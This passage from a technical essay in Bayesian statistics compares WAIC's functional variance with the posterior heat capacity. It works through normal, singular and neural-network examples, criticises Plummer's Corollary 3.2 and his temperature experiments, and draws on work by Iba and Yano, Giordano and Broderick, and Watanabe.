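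∂⟨f⟩/∂βᵢ = Cov(f, ℓᵢ), so ∂⟨ℓᵢ⟩/∂βᵢ = Var(ℓᵢ)

The second equation gives the self-response of point i, which is the rate at which the point's mean log likelihood rises with its weight. This rate is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and extra weight on a point never worsens the posterior's average fit to that point.

The n self-responses add up to V. If all the weights are raised together, the total response is Var(H) instead, because each ⟨ℓᵢ⟩ also responds to the weights of the other points.

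The two sums reflect different changes in the posterior. In the normal model with data points at −1 and 1, raising both weights equally narrows the posterior but leaves its centre in place, because the points' effects on the centre cancel. Raising only one weight moves the centre towards that point. With more data, this movement accounts for nearly all of V, while Var(H) still comes entirely from the change in width.

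### Why the pull of a training point sets the gap

A training point differs from a new point only in that it has pulled the posterior towards itself, since both come from the same distribution. The other n − 1 training points affect the loss on both in the same way, so their effects cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. The gap between training and generalization error therefore depends on the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, not on the off-diagonal ones.

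Leave-one-out cross-validation turns a training point into a new one by lowering its weight from β to zero. The average loss on the point then rises by exactly

∫₀^β Var_α(ℓᵢ) dα

where Var_α is the variance when point i has weight α and every other point has weight β. The correction in WAIC replaces the variance along this path with its value at α = β, where the point has its full weight.

In the normal model at β = 1 with 10 data points, removing a point 2 units from the sample mean raises that point's average loss by 0.475, while its self-response is 0.405. With 100 data points, the increase is 0.0407 and the self-response is 0.0401. The self-response underestimates the increase because the posterior becomes more sensitive to the point as the point's weight falls.

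Iba and Yano (2022) turn this argument into a proof in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions*. They expand the loss on the removed point in powers of that point's weight. The first-order term is the self-response, and the remainder is a third-order moment of the posterior at some intermediate weight. The remainder's average over data sets is usually of order n^(−3/2), which is small compared with a gap of order 1/n. The proof also requires the average generalization error to be nearly the same for n − 1 points as for n.

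That last condition can fail when the prior is strong. Suppose the prior in the normal model carries as much weight as the data and is centred 2 units from the true mean. Then V is about 1 in large samples, while n times the true gap is only ½. Removing a point removes its influence on the posterior but also gives a misleading prior more influence, and V includes both effects.

Iba and Yano correct for this by adding 1/n of the log prior to each point's log likelihood when they compute the covariance. Iba instead subtracts the average of all n log likelihoods from each ℓᵢ. This amounts to raising the weight of one point while lowering all the weights slightly, so that the total stays the same. The diagonal entries of the adjusted matrix add up to

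V − Var(H)/n

which is the correct ½ in the example. The total variance therefore does have a role in the gap, but only as a correction. With a weak prior Var(H) stays bounded, and the correction disappears as n grows.

### Criteria for other losses

If ν measures a response to data weights, the same method should work when the loss of interest is not the log likelihood. Let sᵢ(w) be the term that point i contributes to the exponent of the posterior, which is βℓᵢ(w) in the tempered case, and let cᵢ(w) be any loss on that point. Iba and Yano estimate the average loss on new data as

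(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨cᵢ⟩ − (1/n) Σᵢ Cov(cᵢ, sᵢ)

They call this the posterior covariance information criterion. Its correction is again a sum over single data points, and one set of posterior draws is enough to compute it. For the log loss, cᵢ = −ℓᵢ, the criterion becomes the Gibbs training loss plus βV/n, which is the Gibbs version of WAIC.

Iba and Yano tested the criterion with logistic regression on 50 training points at a time, drawn from one data set of genuine and forged banknotes and another of census incomes. They used three losses, including the misclassification rate, which is not a smooth function of the parameters. Exact leave-one-out cross-validation came very close to the average error on held-out data but required computing a new posterior for each removed point. The covariance criterion also gave good estimates for all three losses. Cross-validation by reweighting a single set of draws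 performed about as well, while a generalized deviance information criterion performed worse.

In a second experiment, Iba and Yano compared the covariance criterion with the reweighting method by fitting a straight line to 50 points, 49 with inputs below 0.5 and one with an input of R. For squared error, the two methods performed equally well up to R = 3, but from R = 4 reweighting was more biased. For absolute error divided by the noise level, reweighting was more biased at every R. The individual covariances also peaked clearly at the outlying point, so they show which observation contributes most to the gap.

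The first version of the criterion addressed cases where training and evaluation use different likelihoods. In *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, Iba and Yano (2021) proved that it is correct on average, up to terms smaller than 1/n, for regular and singular models under conditions like Watanabe's. Where Watanabe's derivation of the gap uses a property of a single normal variable, Iba and Yano use the corresponding property of two correlated normal variables, which is partly why a covariance replaces the variance.

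One example is covariate shift, in which the inputs have a different distribution at test time. The training inputs had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the test inputs had mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. A common remedy is to multiply each training point's log likelihood by r^λ, where r is the ratio of the test density to the training density at that input and λ is a number the user chooses. For a straight-line model, the covariance criterion stayed close to the test error as λ varied, but WAIC with the unweighted likelihood did not. In a singular network with one hidden unit, choosing λ by the covariance criterion gave an average test error close to the lowest achievable, and choosing it by WAIC gave a higher error.

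### Patterns of weight change

The covariance matrix W also describes changes to many weights at once. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of weight changes, and the eigenvalue measures how strongly the posterior responds to that pattern. The eigenvalues add up to V. Iba treats W as a kernel, a measure of similarity between data points. Two points are similar if their log likelihoods rise and fall together across the posterior.

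In Iba's examples the number of clearly non-zero eigenvalues was close to the number of parameters:

| Model and data | Data points | Parameters in the likelihood | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull distribution, lifespans of ancient Egyptian women | 59 | 2 | 2 |
| Cubic regression, known noise level | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Cubic regression, unknown noise level | 30 | 5 | 5 or 6 |
| Smoothed yearly rate, deaths by horse kick in the Prussian army | 280 | 20 | 20 |

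Iba derives this pattern for regular models with weak priors and large samples. The non-zero eigenvalues then approach those of J^(−1/2)IJ^(−1/2), whose trace is the tr(IJ⁻¹) in Takeuchi's criterion. If the model is also realizable, they all approach 1, so V approaches the number of parameters. The horse-kick model has an informative prior that links neighbouring years, and its eigenvalues decline smoothly. Iba suggests that the largest 5 to 10 might be enough for a rough approximation. V is not a parameter count in such a model. Iba describes it as an average response to resampling the data, whereas the largest eigenvalue gives the response to the most disruptive pattern.

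Changing the temperature changes the weights of all data points equally. Iba shows that, in regular models with weak priors, the covariance of any smooth function of the parameters with the total log likelihood shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A change in temperature therefore hardly moves posterior means.

A formula by Thomas and colleagues, which Iba cites, compares the two kinds of change on a single scale. If each weight changes from 1 to 1 + ηᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new posteriors, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is approximately

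½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ηᵢηⱼ

Raising every weight by a small amount ε gives ½ε² Var(H), which involves the heat capacity. The bootstrap draws n points from the data with replacement and computes a new posterior from them, so each ηᵢ is the number of times point i appears, minus one. Averaging the formula over these draws gives ½(V − Var(H)/n), which is about V/2. The average of V/2 over data sets tends to ν at β = 1.

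So ν is roughly how far the posterior moves, in this measure, when a resample replaces the data. The result is exact in the normal model with a flat prior. In large samples, the formula gives ½ when the true variance is 1 and 2 when it is 4, and both values equal ν. In other models the formula is a second-order approximation, which may be inaccurate for singular models because resampling is not a small change.

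### How much a posterior mean would vary between samples

Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, instead use responses to single weights to estimate how much a posterior mean would change if the data were a different random sample. One of their motivating examples is a 2016 US presidential election forecast, which would have been different if the pollsters had happened to interview other people. The bootstrap can estimate this variation but needs a new posterior for every resampled data set.

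Their method needs a single set of posterior draws. For a quantity g(w), it computes a score for each data point,

ψᵢ = n Cov(g, ℓᵢ)

and estimates the sampling variance of ⟨g⟩ as the variance of these scores across data points, divided by n. The score is a Bayesian form of the influence function from robust statistics, which researchers also apply to neural networks. In the normal model with a flat prior and g = θ, ψᵢ is simply the distance of xᵢ from the sample mean. If the true variance is 4, the estimate is about 4/n, which is correct. The posterior variance is 1/n, because the model wrongly assumes that the data have a variance of 1.

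Giordano and Broderick prove that the estimate converges to the right value for regular models with a fixed number of parameters, even if the models are misspecified. The theorem does not cover singular models, whereas the results for WAIC and the 2021 covariance criterion do. If the number of parameters grows with the data, as in a model with a separate parameter for each of many small groups, the error need not vanish as n grows, although they argue that it is small if the data determine the group parameters fairly precisely.

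When g is the log likelihood of point j, the scores are n times the entries in row j of W. The off-diagonal entries therefore affect how much a prediction varies between samples, even though they cancel out of the gap between training and generalization error.

### Is this only cross-validation restated?

One objection is that the sensitivity interpretation adds nothing to leave-one-out cross-validation. Removing a point changes its weight, and V estimates the effect to first order. Watanabe had already proved that WAIC and cross-validation agree closely on each large data set, and Iba and Yano's 2022 proof starts from cross-validation.

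The objection is partly right. Calculating ν, or showing that it is finite, still requires Watanabe's analysis of the loss near the best parameters.

But cross-validation estimates the loss without identifying the features of the posterior that determine it, so it cannot show which of two sums over the same matrix is the right one. The self-response can, because it explains why the diagonal entries belong in the gap, why the others cancel, and why the variance becomes a covariance when training and evaluation use different functions. It also holds in Watanabe's example of a singular, misspecified model where ν is infinite.

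The researchers who developed these methods mostly don't use thermal language. Iba and Yano call β a learning rate and write about sensitivity, and Giordano and Broderick use the vocabulary of robust statistics. Watanabe calls β the inverse temperature and −log Z a free energy, but he calls V the functional variance and says that it shows "the fluctuation of the posterior distribution".

Physicists call this kind of response a susceptibility. In Plummer's framework, the field is extra weight on a data point, and β times the self-response is the susceptibility of that point's log likelihood. Singular fluctuation is therefore half the sum of n such susceptibilities, averaged over data sets in the limit of large n.

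## Whether the two variances agree

The singular fluctuation ν sums the responses to the weights of single data points, while the heat capacity C measures the response to temperature. The two are equal in a regular, realizable model. A few other models are simple enough that we can calculate both variances and check whether they still agree.

### A normal model that assumes the wrong variance

Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and a variance fixed at 1, and the prior on μ is flat. The tempered posterior of μ is then normal around the sample mean x̄, with variance 1/(nβ). Write δ for μ − x̄ and rᵢ for xᵢ − x̄. Apart from a constant, the log likelihood of point i is

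ℓᵢ = rᵢδ − ½δ²

Because δ is symmetric around zero, δ and δ² are uncorrelated, and their variances are 1/(nβ) and 2/(nβ)². Hence

Var(ℓᵢ) = rᵢ²/(nβ) + 1/(2n²β²)

Adding up the n variances, with s² for the average of the rᵢ², gives

V = s²/β + 1/(2nβ²)

As n grows, V tends to σ²/β, so ν = (β/2)(σ²/β) = σ²/2.

In the total energy, the terms rᵢδ cancel because the rᵢ add up to zero. What remains is a constant plus ½nδ², so

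Var(H) = 1/(2β²) and C = ½

This holds exactly for every data set, sample size and temperature, and the true variance σ² does not appear in it. At β = 1 and for large n, three values of σ² give:

| True variance σ² | V | Var(H) | ν | C | n times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last column, the gap between the Gibbs generalization and training losses, can be calculated without either variance. Apart from a shared constant, the generalization loss is ½(σ² + x̄² + 1/(nβ)) and the training loss is ½(s² + 1/(nβ)). Since x̄² averages σ²/n and s² averages σ²(1 − 1/n), the average gap is exactly σ²/n, which equals 2ν/n, at every sample size and temperature. Replacing ν with C would give 1/n, which is correct only when σ² = 1. For 100 data points with variance 4, the average gap is 0.04, but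 using C gives 0.01.

The covariance matrix that Iba studies shows why σ² affects only one of the two sums. In this model, the matrix has two eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. One is the list of residuals rᵢ, with eigenvalue s²/β, and the other gives every data point the same weight, with eigenvalue 1/(2nβ²). V is the sum of the two eigenvalues, and the first dominates. Var(H) is n times the second eigenvalue and does not involve the first.

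The same pattern holds for regular models with d parameters. Watanabe proved that the average of V tends to tr(IJ⁻¹)/β, while equipartition gives d/(2β²) for Var(H). So ν equals C exactly when tr(IJ⁻¹) = d. Realizable models satisfy this condition, but so do some misspecified ones. For example, if each data point is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the true variance is 1 and both ν and C are ½, although no normal distribution produces such data. Agreement between ν and C is therefore not evidence that the model is correct.

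### Testing Corollary 3.2

At β = 1, Plummer's Corollary 3.2 equates ½V with ½Var(H). In the normal model, however, ½V is ½s² + 1/(4n) and ½Var(H) is ¼. For 100 points from a standard normal distribution, ½V averages 0.4975, about twice ½Var(H). More data do not remove the discrepancy, since ½V tends to ½ as n grows.

In large samples, the corollary holds in this model only if σ² = ½, when the covariances between different data points add up to zero. The corollary makes ν half of C, and at this value of σ² they are ¼ and ½. They are equal only if σ² = 1, where the corollary fails.

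The factor of two also causes a contradiction within the paper. Plummer states that ν tends to d/2 in regular models, but the corollary implies d/4. The estimator in the appendix of the March 2026 version has the same problem. At β = 1 it equals half of Var(H), so in the normal model it returns ¼ for every data set. Doubling it would give the right answer only when the true variance σ² is 1.

The more cautious wording in Plummer's second paper, that ν is the leading contribution of log-likelihood fluctuations to the free-energy curvature, also fails this test, because ν is 2 and the entire curvature is ½ when σ² = 4 and β = 1.

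### A singular model with one parameter

In the normal model, ν varied while C stayed fixed. In a singular model, both can differ from their regular values. For example, suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution, the model is a normal distribution with mean w² and variance 1, and the prior is smooth and positive at w = 0, the only optimal parameter. The excess loss is ½w⁴, so λ = ¼.

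Let v = √n w² and g = √n x̄. Across data sets, g is a standard normal variable. Measured from its value at w = 0, the energy is

H − H₀ = ½v² − gv

A flat prior on w near zero gives v a prior density proportional to v^(−1/2), so the posterior density of v is proportional to

v^(−1/2) exp(−β(½v² − gv)), for v ≥ 0

The sample size no longer appears. For large n, the log likelihood of point i varies across the posterior by about xᵢv/√n, and the xᵢ² average 1, so V tends to Var(v). Averaging over g then gives

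ν = (β/2) E[Var(v)] and C = β² E[Var(½v² − gv)]

Both have a closed form at high temperature. If n goes to infinity first and β then goes to zero, the term in g drops out, and ½βv² follows a gamma distribution with shape ¼. C therefore tends to ¼, while ν tends to

¼ − (Γ(¾)/Γ(¼))² ≈ 0.136

where Γ is the gamma function.

The subtracted term comes from the posterior mean of v, which is positive because w² is never negative. The variance of v is therefore smaller than its mean square. So the two quantities differ by almost a factor of two even where the noise in the data has no effect and C equals λ exactly.

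At β = 1 the average over g requires numerical integration. Writing m for the posterior mean of v, integration by parts reduces both variances to functions of g and m:

Var(v) = ½ + gm − m²

Var(H) = ¼ − ¼gm + ¼g² Var(v)

For five values of g, these formulas give:

| g = √n x̄ | V | Var(H) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.066 | 0.415 |
| −1 | 0.127 | 0.354 |
| 0 | 0.272 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 1.004 | 0.402 |

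The two variances can move in opposite directions. Between g = −2 and g = 1, V rises ninefold while Var(H) falls by more than half. When the sample mean is negative, the model cannot match it, so the posterior concentrates near w = 0. The predictions hardly vary, which makes V small, but the energy rises in proportion to v instead of v², and its variance is larger than at g = 0. At g = 2, the posterior of w has a peak on each side of zero, and V is close to 1, its value for an ordinary normal mean.

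Averaged over g, V is 0.346 and Var(H) is 0.277, so ν(1) ≈ 0.173 and C ≈ 0.277. The gap between training and generalization loss again provides a check, since n times the gap is the average of gm. Computing that average by direct integration also gives 0.346, or 2ν. Using C in place of ν would overestimate the gap by 60%. Corollary 3.2 fails here too, because ½V averages 0.173 while ½Var(H) averages 0.138.

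Gelman and colleagues point out that the log likelihood of a singular model does not follow the chi-squared pattern that gives a variance of d/2. Watanabe attributes the difference between the two variances in singular models to correlations between different best parameters, which persist however large n becomes. The present model has a single best parameter, so such correlations cannot be the only cause, and a loss flatter than quadratic is enough to make the variances differ.

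C can also be smaller than ν in singular models. If the mean is w³ instead of w², λ is 1/6, and the same calculation at β = 1 gives ν ≈ 0.278 and C ≈ 0.257. This ν is close to the 0.274 that Shirodkar obtained by simulation. At high temperature both ν and C tend to 1/6, because w³ takes positive and negative values symmetrically and the posterior mean of v goes to zero.

Some singular models satisfy ν = C at every temperature. For example, in the model with mean ab and true mean 0, ν is ½ at every temperature, so C also tends to ½.

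### Two penalties for one neural network

Watanabe (2010) compared the two variances in a larger model, a singular neural network with 18 parameters. For each of 100 training sets, he ran the Metropolis sampler ten times from different starting points to reduce the risk of it getting stuck. He discarded the first 100,000 steps of each run and then kept 200 parameter vectors, one every 100 steps.

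Besides WAIC, whose penalty at β = 1 is V/n, Watanabe computed the deviance information criterion (DIC) both with the penalty 2Var(H)/n and in the version based on the posterior mean. He reported these results, with the loss of the true distribution on the relevant data subtracted:

| Quantity | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 | 1 |
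| Bayes training error | −0.0511 | 0.0165 | −0.854 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 | 0.0134 | −0.873 |
| DIC with total variance | 0.0415 | 0.0235 | −0.327 |
| DIC with posterior mean | −35.1 | 19.1 | 0.031 |

On average, WAIC was within one standard error of the generalization error. The DIC with total variance was 57% too high, or about five standard errors. The DIC version with the posterior mean was useless here.

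Subtracting the training error from each criterion recovers the variances. V averaged 15.8 and Var(H) averaged 9.3, so the covariances between different data points added up to about −6.5. These averages give ν ≈ 7.9 and C ≈ 9.3, while λ is about 5.6. ν and C differ by more than three standard errors, counting only the error from the limited number of training sets.

In a regular, realizable model with 18 parameters, λ, ν and the heat capacity would all be 9. The measured heat capacity is close to 9, so Var(H) at β = 1 would not have shown that this network is singular. Both λ and ν are clearly below 9.

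Subtracting λ from this value of C reproduces the estimate of 3.6 for ν′(1), so the estimate is not an independent test of the relation C = λ + β²ν′(β). An independent test would require measuring V at a second temperature.

In general, the bias of the DIC with total variance is 2(C − ν)/n, which can be positive or negative. It is positive for the neural network and for the model with mean w², where it is about 0.21/n. For the normal model with true variance 4, the bias is −3/n. The correct Bayes generalization error for that model is 0.5/n, so the criterion estimates the error as −2.5/n on average and makes the model look better than the best parameter.

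### Which variance is easier to estimate

The two variances also differ in how reliably they can be estimated. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) describes the variance-based parameter count in the DIC as "notoriously unreliable" and, like Gelman and colleagues, considers V more stable.

The size of this advantage can be worked out for a regular, realizable model with d parameters. H is then a constant plus a multiple of a chi-squared variable, whose long tail makes its variance hard to estimate. V is approximately the sum of d variances of independent normal coordinates, and their sampling errors partly cancel. For S independent posterior draws, the relative standard errors are

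√((2 + 12/d)/S) for Var(H) and √(2/(dS)) for V

Estimating Var(H) to the same relative accuracy as V therefore takes (d + 6) times as many draws. For one parameter the factor is 7, and for 18 parameters it is 24.

In the normal model, the exact value of Var(H) is the same for every data set, while V changes with the sample variance. But in Watanabe's experiment, the published standard deviations and correlations imply that Var(H) varied between training sets by about 28% of its average, and V by about 14%.

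### More parameters than data points

All the limits so far keep the number of parameters fixed while n grows. *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance* (Okuno and Yano, 2021) studies linear regression with at least as many coefficients as data points. The coefficients have independent normal priors with variance proportional to 1/n, so the prior keeps its influence as n grows. The generalization gap is the difference between the Gibbs losses on new and old outcomes at the same inputs, summed over the n points.

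Let the noise variance be 1, and let A be the n × n matrix that turns the observed outcomes into the model's fitted values. Because the prior pulls the coefficients towards zero, the fitted values are wrong on average by amounts bᵢ, which form a vector b. Okuno and Yano proved that the gap is tr A, the sum of the diagonal entries of A. Averaged over the noise in the outcomes, the two variances miss the gap by

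E[V] − gap = −(3/2) Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ² + Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ(A²)ᵢᵢ + Σᵢ Aᵢᵢbᵢ²

E[Var(H)] − gap = −(3/2) tr A² + tr A³ + bᵀAb

The entry Aᵢᵢ measures how strongly outcome i affects its own fitted value. If no single point dominates the fit, each Aᵢᵢ is of order 1/n, and the first two terms in the error of V disappear as n grows. The corresponding terms for Var(H) also include the off-diagonal entries of A, and these do not disappear. Okuno and Yano conclude that Var(H) is a biased estimate of the gap even in large samples.

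The simplest case is a very weak prior and inputs that vary in only k directions. A then has k eigenvalues equal to 1, and the rest are zero. The gap is k, V tends to k, and Var(H) is k/2. Doubling Var(H) therefore gives the gap in this case, but not in general. A direction with eigenvalue a adds a to the gap, and doubling Var(H) leaves an error of a(1 − a)(1 − 2a) for that direction, even without the shrinkage term. This error is zero only when a is 0, ½ or 1.

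If the true coefficients are drawn at random from the prior, each direction adds a − ½a² to the average of Var(H). This is nearly all of the direction's contribution to the gap when the prior dominates and a is close to 0, but only about half of it when the data dominate and a is close to 1. Converting Var(H) into the gap therefore requires knowing how much the data determine each direction.

Okuno and Yano also state a theorem that V is correct on average in large samples if the total variance of the inputs and a measure of the size of the coefficients stay bounded. These conditions are too weak, because they allow cases where the third term in the error of V does not vanish. Suppose every input is the same standard normal variable divided by √p, where p is the number of coefficients, and every true coefficient is 1/√p. If the prior carries as much weight as the data, the conditions hold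 and the gap tends to 0.5, but V tends to 0.875. The prior here is centred far from the truth relative to its width, as in the earlier normal example where a misleading prior inflated V. Var(H) is much further from the gap, growing like n/8 and reaching about 25 at n = 200.

Large models might also have many independent parts, in which case most covariances could vanish. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) proved that the losses on two data points have zero posterior covariance if they depend on separate sets of weights, each trained on its own part of the data. They consider such a clean separation somewhat unrealistic for neural networks.

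Even complete separation would not make the two variances equal, because V and Var(H) would each be a sum over the parts, and the covariances within each part would remain. For example, two separate normal means, each with its own large data set of variance 1, give V = 2 and Var(H) = 1 at β = 1.

### The cases side by side

The values below are limits for large n, except those for the neural network, which are estimates at n = 200. Values given without a temperature hold at every fixed β.

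| Case | λ | ν | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and realizable, d parameters | d/2 | d/2 | d/2 |
| Regular and misspecified, d parameters | d/2 | ½ tr(IJ⁻¹) | d/2 |
| Normal mean, true variance 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Singular, under Watanabe's conditions | λ | ν(β) | λ + β²ν′(β) |
| Mean ab, true mean 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean w², true mean 0, β → 0 after n → ∞ | 0.25 | 0.136 | 0.25 |
| Mean w², true mean 0, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.277 |
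| Mean w³, true mean 0, β = 1 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.257 |
| Neural network with surplus hidden units, β = 1 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

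## What curves and peaks against temperature show

Most of the comparisons so far fix the temperature. Plummer varies it in experiments that try to show that ν tracks how the posterior reorganizes. Physicists use heat capacity this way because it often peaks where a material's structure changes, such as when a magnet loses its magnetization. A similar match in Bayesian models would support a thermal interpretation of ν even though Corollary 3.2 fails.

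The first version of Plummer's paper on specific heat, *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models* (2025), described ten experiments. The March 2026 revision replaced them with two, and Plummer's second paper added three more.

### Curves that fall together

The revised paper begins with 200 points from a mixture of two normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. It then considers reduced-rank regression with eight inputs, six outputs, 200 training points and noise of standard deviation 0.5. The true coefficient matrix B has rank 2. In the model, B is parameterized as UVᵀ with two hidden units, so the fitted rank equals the true rank. The entries of U and V have standard normal priors, and the noise level is unknown. Plummer sampled the posterior at seven values of β from 0.25 to 2, using four chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

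In both models, the estimate of ν fell smoothly as β rose, and so did the posterior variances of quantities that describe the model's structure. For the mixture, Plummer used the share of the data in one component. For the regression, the quantities were the overall size of B and its effective rank, (Σsⱼ)²/Σsⱼ², where the sⱼ are the singular values of B. Plummer concludes that ν measures how strongly the posterior still fluctuates along singular directions.

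These data cannot distinguish between the rival accounts of ν, because both models behave like regular ones near the true parameters. Swapping the labels of the mixture's components produces a second copy of the posterior, but each copy has an ordinary quadratic peak. In the regression, U and V together have 28 entries, and 4 directions of change leave B unchanged. The other 24 directions and the noise level give 25 parameters that affect the predictions, so λ, ν and C should all be about half that number, or 12.5.

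The regular theory also predicts how each quantity changes with temperature when n is large and d directions affect the predictions:

| Quantity | Value | Change from β = 0.25 to β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance of a typical smooth function | proportional to 1/β | falls eightfold |
| V | d/β | falls eightfold |
| (β/2)V | d/2 | none |
| (β²/2)V | βd/2 | rises eightfold |
| Var(H) | d/(2β²) | falls 64-fold |
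| C | d/2 | none |

Raising β narrows the whole posterior, so nearly every variance shrinks. A straight-line regression, which has no singular directions, would therefore also show variances falling together. The approximation is rougher for the mixture, whose components overlap heavily. At β = 0.25, its 200 points count as only 50.

The falling curve also doesn't fit either of the factors that Plummer puts in front of V, β/2 and β²/2. The regression estimate should stay near 12.5 with β/2, and rise from about 3 to 25 with β²/2, which the experimental part of the paper uses. Only V itself, or a constant multiple of it, falls in proportion to 1/β, so the plotted curve probably leaves out the temperature factor.

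Plotting V and Var(H) on the same axes would have been more informative, because they fall at different rates even in a regular model.

Plummer also compared the gap between training and generalization error with 2ν/n over independent data sets, and found agreement within Monte Carlo uncertainty. This check can distinguish between the two sums because, in the regression at β = 1, V gives a predicted gap of about 25/200 = 0.125, while the appendix's formula based on the total variance gives half that. If the agreement is close, the estimates must have come from the pointwise variances, which supports Watanabe's definition of ν rather than its identification with C.

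### Stuck chains and singular truths

One of the ten original experiments shows clearly that V ignores symmetry. In a model where μ and −μ give the same predictions, Plummer tracked the entropy of the sign of μ, which is log 2 ≈ 0.693 when both signs are equally probable. The results at β = 1 were:

| Data points | Estimate of ν | Entropy of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.692 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.693 |
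| 200 | 0.48 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.562 |

The estimate of ν stays near ½, the value for one ordinary parameter, even when the posterior is split evenly between two signs, because changing the sign does not change any prediction.

Plummer attributes the drop in entropy at 1,000 points to the data breaking the symmetry. But if the symmetry is exact and the prior respects it, no amount of data can favour one sign. The entropy of 0.562 matches a split of one quarter to three quarters, which would result if one of four chains had stayed on one side and three on the other, so the sampler is a more likely cause than the posterior. Reordering hidden units never changes the likelihood, so the same objection applies to Plummer's small network with several hidden units, where the entropy of the units' order eventually fell as the sample grew.

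Another experiment fitted a mixture of two normal components to data from a single normal distribution. The true distribution is singular for this model, so ν and C could differ. With a prior that favours very unequal weights, the estimate of ν peaked at an intermediate temperature, where the posterior put an intermediate amount of probability near the boundary at which one component vanishes. With a prior that keeps the weights nearly equal, the peak disappeared. Plummer's results show that the prior matters near such a boundary, but they do not include a comparison with Var(H).

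The first version also tested the gap formula across four kinds of singularity. The measured gaps shrank as n grew, but the ratio of the gap to 2ν/n differed substantially from 1. Plummer treats 1/n scaling as the correct test and attributes the different constants to smaller corrections. That defence is weak because the formula also predicts the constant, 2ν. If the corrections shrank faster than 1/n, the ratio would approach 1 as n grew, but Plummer describes the ratios as relatively stable.

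### Peaks in the second paper

In the second paper, Plummer varies β over several orders of magnitude and looks for peaks in susceptibility, which is β times the posterior variance of an order parameter. The models are a mixture of normal distributions, a reduced-rank regression, and a network with ten hidden units that learns a task defined by another network. Plummer does not give the sample sizes or priors.

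In every model the order parameter changed smoothly and its susceptibility peaked. The figures use the average of |μ| for the mixture and the second singular value of B for the regression, although the main text describes the effective number of occupied components and the effective rank. For the network, each unit has an amplitude sⱼ = |aⱼ||wⱼ|, the product of its outgoing and incoming weights. The order parameter is

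N_eff = (Σⱼ sⱼ)² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

N_eff equals 10 when all ten amplitudes are equal and 1 when a single unit dominates. It fell as β rose. Plummer interprets the peak as marking the temperature at which networks with different numbers of active units coexist.

The choice of order parameters weakens this interpretation. Plummer describes the mixture's peak as symmetry breaking between μ and −μ, but the order parameter |μ| has the same value for both. Plummer also requires an order parameter to depend only on the predictions, and N_eff does not meet this requirement. Splitting one hidden unit into two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight, raises N_eff from 1 to 2 but leaves the network's function unchanged.

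A susceptibility can also peak when nothing reorganizes. Take the normal model with variance 1, a sample mean of 0, and a normal prior on θ with mean 0 and variance v₀. The tempered posterior is a single normal distribution at every β. With θ² as the order parameter, the susceptibility is

χ = 2β / (nβ + 1/v₀)²

It rises from zero, peaks at nβ = 1/v₀, where the data and the prior carry equal weight, and then falls as 1/β. No two structures compete at the peak. Any order parameter produces a peak like this if its variance is finite under the prior and eventually falls faster than 1/β.

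Plummer links the peaks to WAIC's complexity term V, which declines in the figures as β rises, and concludes that predictive variability is highest where the susceptibility peaks. But if V falls throughout the range, it is highest at the smallest β, not at the peak. Plummer does not report the heat capacity for these experiments, so the experiments do not test whether ν or C follows the transitions more closely.

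### When the posterior divides between two regions

A peak in the total variance is informative when two regions of parameter space fit the data differently and both have substantial probability. Suppose the posterior puts probability p on one region and 1 − p on another, with a difference of ΔH between their mean energies. Then

Var(H) = p Var₁(H) + (1 − p) Var₂(H) + p(1 − p)(ΔH)²

where Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances within the regions. The last term is largest, for a given ΔH, when the regions are equally probable.

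The free-energy expansion gives a rough value for ΔH at that point. A region contributes about exp(−βE) n^(−λ) to the partition function, where E is its lowest energy and λ its own learning coefficient. Suppose n = 1,000, β = 1, and a simple region's λ is 1 lower than a complex region's. The two are equally probable when the complex region's lowest energy is lower by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. Each region's average energy is above its minimum by λ/β, so the difference in average energy is smaller by 1. This gives ΔH ≈ 5.9, and the split adds ¼ × 5.9² ≈ 8.7 to Var(H).

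If the two learning coefficients are 1 and 2, the variance within the regions is only about 1.5, so the split raises Var(H) about sevenfold. The peak is broad, however. Under the same approximation, the complex region's probability rises from 10% at β ≈ 0.61 to 90% at β ≈ 1.36. Larger samples make the peak narrower and increase its height roughly in proportion to (log n)².

The functional variance responds differently. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two regions in the mean log likelihood of point i. The split adds

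p(1 − p) Σᵢ Δᵢ²

to V. The sum of the Δᵢ determines ΔH, but V depends on the sum of their squares. If the complex region contains the truth and the two regions make similar predictions, the average of Δᵢ² is about twice the average of Δᵢ. In the example, Σᵢ Δᵢ² is then about 12, and V gains about 3. Var(H) gains nearly three times as much, and its advantage grows with log n.

V can jump while Var(H) does not if the differences in log likelihood cancel across the data points. Suppose a normal model with variance 1 allows only two means, −0.1 and 0.1, with equal prior probability. The data are 1,000 points with a mean of exactly 0 and an average square of 1. Both means fit the data equally well, so each has posterior probability ½ and Var(H) is zero. But switching from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the log likelihood of each point by 0.2xᵢ. The squares of these changes add up to 40, and V is a quarter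 of that sum, or 10, because the two means are equally likely. C does not reflect this split of the posterior between two different predictions.

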